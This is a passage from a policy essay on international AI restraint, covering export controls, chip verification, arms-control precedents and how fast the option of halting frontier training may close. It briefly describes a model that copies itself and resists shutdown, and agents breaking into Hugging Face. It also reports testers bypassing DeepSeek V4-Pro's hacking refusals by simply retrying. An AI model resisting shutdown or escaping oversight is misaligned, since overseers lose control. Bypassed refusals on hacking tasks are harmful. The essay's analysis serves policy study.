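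China's government could probably restrain its AI developers quickly if it decided to. It has few large AI companies to supervise, and they are in no position to defy it or finance political opposition. But it has so far lacked a reason to restrain them while American companies remain ahead.

### Export controls

Chips give the United States power over Chinese developers even without an agreement between the two countries. In October 2022 it began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them.

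A new rule is meant to close this gap. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for the advanced AI chips they use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could hurt Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to these chips entirely.

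If that happens, the controls will have passed the test for capacity, because they will have slowed Moonshot's development against its wishes. The delay would be longer than any American frontier company has accepted. However, the estimate is conditional and anonymous, and a company might exaggerate the harm to discourage the rule or play it down to reassure investors. Slower releases would also not necessarily be safer, because a developer short of computing power may well cut safety tests before training.

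For people who want restraint everywhere, the rule's main benefit is indirect. If Chinese companies fall further behind, American ones can slow down without losing their lead. But they can also keep racing, because the rule doesn't require them to slow down.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs will test a fragile détente. Because the United States is already working to deny China computing power, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for a joint limit has the same purpose. The controls also give China a strong incentive to make its own chips, which would eventually weaken American leverage. And Washington has treated the controls as something to trade. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved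 Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praises the incident hotline. These aims are compatible if the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but that requires the United States to offer to relax them in exchange for something. Belfield proposes such an exchange. His Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the best chips only if an international agency certified their regulation of frontier AI. China might still refuse, since it would be accepting inspection in return for chips it hopes to make itself.

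### What verification would require

To enforce a limit on training, each side would need to know where the other's advanced chips are and what they are doing. Belfield suggests building up the necessary checks gradually:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique number in a register, and a record follows it from owner to owner.
- Companies notify officials before a large training run.
- Data centres report how much computing power their customers use, without revealing who the customers are.
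- Inspectors visit to confirm that the chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them.

In one technique he cites, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, so the owner's research stays secret.

A cruder limit would need much less cooperation. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit, proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can detect large sites under construction, so neither country would have to admit inspectors to count them. The cap would not affect existing data centres, which could still train a dangerous model, but it could slow the growth that self-improving AI is likely to need.

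Neither a chip register nor a cap on data centres would reveal research into better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks ruling out secret research would take a frightening amount of surveillance. Without it, two governments that had agreed to limit computing power could keep racing to use that power more efficiently.

The START treaties between Washington and Moscow show that enemies can accept intrusive checks. The first, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads, as the treaty counted them, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles carried unique identifiers, the two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country could cover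 them to hide their design.

Those covers are an encouraging precedent for auditing chips without seeing what they compute. But a missile has one purpose, whereas the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. The treaties were also slow to negotiate, with talks on the first taking nine years, and they depended on political goodwill. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

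Arms control offers less help with another problem Carlsmith raises, which is how to decide when development may continue. He thinks a good agreement should let development resume once it is safe, so somebody must judge the evidence. Within a country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that does not compete with it. An international body would employ people from rival states, so an American company that submitted its evidence would have to assume that China would soon have its secrets, which could speed up any hidden project. The two sides could share everything, but the leader would give away its advantage. They could also stop without a procedure for resuming, but Carlsmith thinks this would make the agreement worse and harder to win support for. He hopes that AI tools or a more neutral evaluator might solve this problem, but nobody has yet created either for this purpose.

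Even good inspections can only reveal violations, not prevent them. Carlsmith suggests that countries in an agreement might put approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. This could deter cheating, but it could also turn a dispute over a training run into a war. He is also wary of a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that countries threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, because the threat fails if one country develops a good defence.

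### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith supports restraint but warns that it could make things worse, and his greatest concern is that it might concentrate power. Ordinary domestic regulation does not worry him much, because a regulator can certify aircraft, for example, without building any. But there is no neutral regulator between states, so the easiest way to control AI may be to merge all development into one project or to let one country become strong enough to impose its rules on everyone. Whoever ran such a system could abuse it on a scale that no aviation regulator could.

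He replies that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or government, and that slower development would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. An agreement could divide oversight among several bodies and expire unless its members renewed it. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might join to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The concern is most serious for a worldwide halt enforced by one power, and applies little to a hotline or a set of common tests.

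Restraint could also help authoritarian states gain on democracies, if only democracies regulated their companies or if a joint pause gave a country that was behind time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but he expects that in practice the leading country would often lose some of its advantage. Amodei would keep the export controls and ask for a modest slowdown rather than a halt. That reduces the danger for the United States but also makes the deal less attractive to China.

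Badly judged efforts might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Amodei wrote in January that some of the least sensible people had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. Kraus's account of the retreat from safety only partly supports him. Some Republicans came to distrust the phrase "AI safety", but they associated it more with left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation than with calls for a pause.

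Even if everything goes well, people will die during a delay whom advanced AI might have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, concluded in 2026 that a delay of a few years at most would usually be worthwhile. In his model, the value of waiting depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during the delay, so even a high risk does not justify waiting if waiting does not reduce it.

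Carlsmith makes a similar calculation but gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

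A temporary pause might also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the chance of this is considerable, and compares such a pause to restrictions involving human genomes that society may never lift. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he does not expect any halt to be permanent. He would prefer rules that state, at each new level of capability, what a developer must show before moving to the next.

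The most common objection is that none of this will happen. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complains that people usually dismiss the idea before giving it much thought. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in this kind of race. When Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Musk said he supported a slowdown.

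## Whether restraint stays possible long enough

The fifth premise is that safety-minded actors gain power while restraint is still feasible. It could fail even if public opinion, elections and diplomacy all favored them. Leaders can change their minds within months, as Musk did in 2026, but by the time enough of them want to restrain frontier AI, doing so may have become much harder.

Peter Barnett describes how this could happen in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier development, and he helped write the proposed treaty that his analysis relies on. So he has a reason to stress how quickly the means of restraint are disappearing. But his question also matters to people who think a halt would be unjustified today and only want to keep the option.

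### What governments would have to keep

Barnett asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient limits if they came to see further development as unacceptably risky. He assumes they would ban training runs above a compute threshold. To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check each other's compliance. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, such as research into ways to train more capable models with less compute. People could keep using existing models.

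That last permission assumes that no existing model is what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous. His term covers models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. According to Amodei, AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so some current models arguably qualify. If they do, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them.

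Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring |
| Training threshold | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that gain ability by running longer | Training across scattered clusters; failure of limits on research | None |
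| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one author's judgments, but they follow a sensible pattern. All five developments in the first column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy endlessly. Chips are physical objects that a government can at least look for, and political obstacles can disappear after an election or a frightening incident. The problems also make each other worse. For example, cheaper training is a bigger threat if many chips are outside the monitored sites.

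### How fast training gets cheaper

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods divide that number by three every year. With the same type of chip and training time, a developer would need only 100 chips after about 6.3 years, or after about 1.7 years if the number fell by a factor of 60 each year. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $3.4 million at their 2022 launch price, which many ordinary companies could afford.

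Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, which differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied how much pretraining computation language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to reach a given level of performance. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

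The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Barnett's colleague Scher (2025). For each of a range of scores on an index of general ability, Scher found the model that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. This shows how fast followers can reproduce what the leaders have done. It includes gains from later stages of training and from distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's output.

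Scher's results for individual scores ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. His figure of 60 is an average weighted by his own judgment, and the median was 16. He expected a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200. A commenter on the post thought the method was unreliable, partly because newer models may be tuned to do well on tests. But the commenter predicted that the computation needed for one score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

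At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a factor of 1.6 by studying a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must all use the same data and models of nearly the same size, so the result excludes gains from better data and from improvements that only help large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1 to 300, including their error margins. Few developers reveal how much computation they use, and tests soon become too easy to track progress. The article's best guess for all stages of training is 10, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 50.

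| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Years from 100,000 chips to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed data | 1.6 | 14.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 3.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.7 |

The speed at which followers catch up is the right measure for Barnett's purpose, because it determines when a small group could train a dangerous model. But Scher measured it in a world without restraint. If governments banned the training of dangerous models, followers would have none to learn from and would probably catch up more slowly.

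Limits on computing power might also slow the discovery of better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs at several sizes and found that most improvements saved little computation. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older design to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Researchers who could only run small experiments might therefore overlook the next such advance.

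This evidence suggests, though not strongly, that restraint will stay possible for at least two years. Epoch AI points out that the experiments were tiny, so the estimates for frontier models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, and those improvements may explain why models had recently gotten better without much more training computation.

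### Where the chips are

The hardware is still concentrated enough to control. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three firms make most of the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

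But governments could track nearly every chip and still miss enough to train a dangerous model. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If governments lost track of 1%, they would miss 200,000 chips, twice as many as the training run in the example needs.

Export controls have already failed to contain many chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Chips can also reach China legally. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that a US rule of January 2026 could allow exports of up to one million chips.

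Training is harder on scattered chips, but developers are getting better at linking distant clusters. Barnett cites recent research on this from frontier companies and points to a smaller group that pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might be able to disguise it.

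Barnett wants new chips to confirm their location securely, and to stop working if they can't. One way to do this is to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to a company in one country had ended up in another, though it would not show what the chip was doing.

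### After a model has been trained

A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett would therefore much rather prevent the training of a dangerous model than control its use. To control its use, officials would have to monitor even small clusters, and either detect forbidden work or check that each chip ran only approved models.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett thinks governments should start monitoring a developer as soon as it has trained such a model, even if the developer never releases it.

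Publishing a model's weights removes most of the remaining control over it. The US government could shut off Fable 5 in June because customers reached it through Anthropic's service. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often train away a model's refusals, and sometimes they don't need to. When the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

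In July 2026 the institute found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By October it was six to seven months on a different measure, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mythos Preview showed its hacking ability in April, so an open model could match it around the end of the year if the gap holds. The institute warns that the gap may not hold after such a large jump. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

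Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But this benefit does not give officials a way to recall an open model that proves too dangerous.

The worst case would be a dangerous model that could find its own computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet as possible responses. He thinks even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

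### Dependence, wealth and automated research

Restraint also becomes harder as more people rely on AI. In the YouGov survey of late 2025, only a minority of Americans expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable. Barnett's regime would let people keep the models they already had, so the main losers at first would be investors in future models.

Those investors have more to lose every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company spending this much needs better models to sell. Barnett expects AI companies to spend their growing wealth on lobbying, and perhaps to use their own models for persuasion, but he thinks their influence can be reversed. The midterm results give him some support.

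Dependence would be a more serious obstacle if a dangerous model were already in wide use, because a government would have to take away something that hospitals, banks and its own agencies relied on. The early return of Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggests that these users might soon want the model back.

AI that automates AI research could weaken restraint directly. Few people can advance the frontier today, so governments could interview them regularly about their work, and a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Neither safeguard would help much if AI systems did the research. An early sign is that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

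Whether automation leads to runaway progress depends on the returns to research. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each improvement could produce a larger one without extra chips. Epoch AI reports estimates above and below this threshold. If the advantages of better methods appear only in large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, automated researchers would need a lot of computing power, which governments could still limit.

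### What could make restraint easier

The largest training runs, however, use about five times more computation each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, the newest models will need bigger and more visible data centres, even as older capabilities become cheap enough for small groups. Governments could then find it easier to restrain the newest models but harder to contain capabilities that were new a few years earlier. Which of these effects matters more depends on how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous.

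Fast growth in chip production also makes a late start less harmful. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, chips sold over the next two years would provide about 84% of all the capacity sold by then, so a rule that applied only to new chips would cover most capacity within two years. The remaining 16% would still be enough for a large training run. Chips typically stop being used at the frontier about four years after release, but older chips could still train a model whose computing requirements had fallen.

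Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the state will keep control of AI. The US government failed to contain encryption in the 1990s, but he says AI is easier to control because it depends on centralised infrastructure, vulnerable investments and official goodwill. He also expects governments to use advanced AI to monitor chips, detect rivals catching up and extend their own lead. Similar tools might help a small regulator, such as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, read far more test results than its staff could alone. But the regulator would probably have to get those tools from the companies it supervises.

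Leicht describes control over AI, which need not lead to restraint. A government could keep the best models to itself and race ahead with them. He dislikes this prospect because intelligence agencies would make secret decisions that outsiders could not correct. He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, and he wants civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share the power.

### Whether anyone would notice a point of no return

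Barnett argues that governments cannot rely on a clear warning before restraint becomes impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous research by itself. Governments might discover the limit only after passing it, so he recommends acting early.

Nobody can name the limit in advance, but some of the steps towards it are easy to recognise. One is the publication of a model's weights, which happens publicly on a known date. Officials also get some notice, because open models usually gain the capabilities of closed ones several months later.

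Researchers can also watch for sudden acceleration. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale. They found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that their method could detect a rapid speed-up. But the method depends on published results, so it would miss a model that a company used only for its own research, and a speed-up would probably begin with such a model.

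Many of the changes Barnett describes would make restraint steadily more burdensome before making it impossible. As training became cheaper, governments could lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters, becoming more intrusive each time, until a single consumer chip was enough to train a dangerous model. Different governments would give up at different stages. There may be no single point of no return, and a government could lose the will to restrain AI long before it lost the ability.

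The argument for acting before the limit is visible also has no obvious stopping point. Someone could have used it to argue for freezing AI development in 2019, when the models were harmless. It is most convincing for precautions that have few downsides.

### The cost of acting early

Barnett proposes several measures that he thinks would keep the option of restraint open at relatively small cost:

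- Find out where existing AI chips are, and enforce export controls more strictly.
- Put location checks in new chips, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Restrict exports of chip-making equipment so that few countries can produce advanced chips.
- Develop technology that can tell training from ordinary use.
- Make developers report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their chip stocks, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station permanent inspectors in the companies.
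- Share information with China, such as the locations of large data centres.

Some of these measures would have bigger drawbacks than he suggests. If small customers had to rent chips, universities and start-ups would depend even more on the handful of companies that own most of them. A chip that stops working when it cannot confirm its location could fail by accident, or let a hacker or a hostile government switch it off. Foreign buyers might then prefer Chinese chips. Huawei lost access to TSMC because of export controls, but it still accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain.

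Governments could also build controls for the wrong technology. Reasoning models such as o1-mini can become more capable by running longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. A law based only on pretraining computation would not have covered this gain. Barnett accepts that a completely new kind of AI could make training thresholds obsolete.

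This objection is much stronger against fixed limits than against gathering information. A register of large chip stocks would help whether governments later decided to limit training, monitor use or catch smugglers. A duty to report dangerous capabilities applies no matter how a model acquired them. A compute threshold can go out of date within months, so a legislature that wants one should probably let a regulator revise it.

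Limits on research are the hardest to justify in advance, because they would stop useful work and require officials to judge which ideas are dangerous. Barnett thinks governments would need some of them to make any restraint last more than a few months. But he does not include them among the steps to take now, and the steps he does include would do little to slow algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse.
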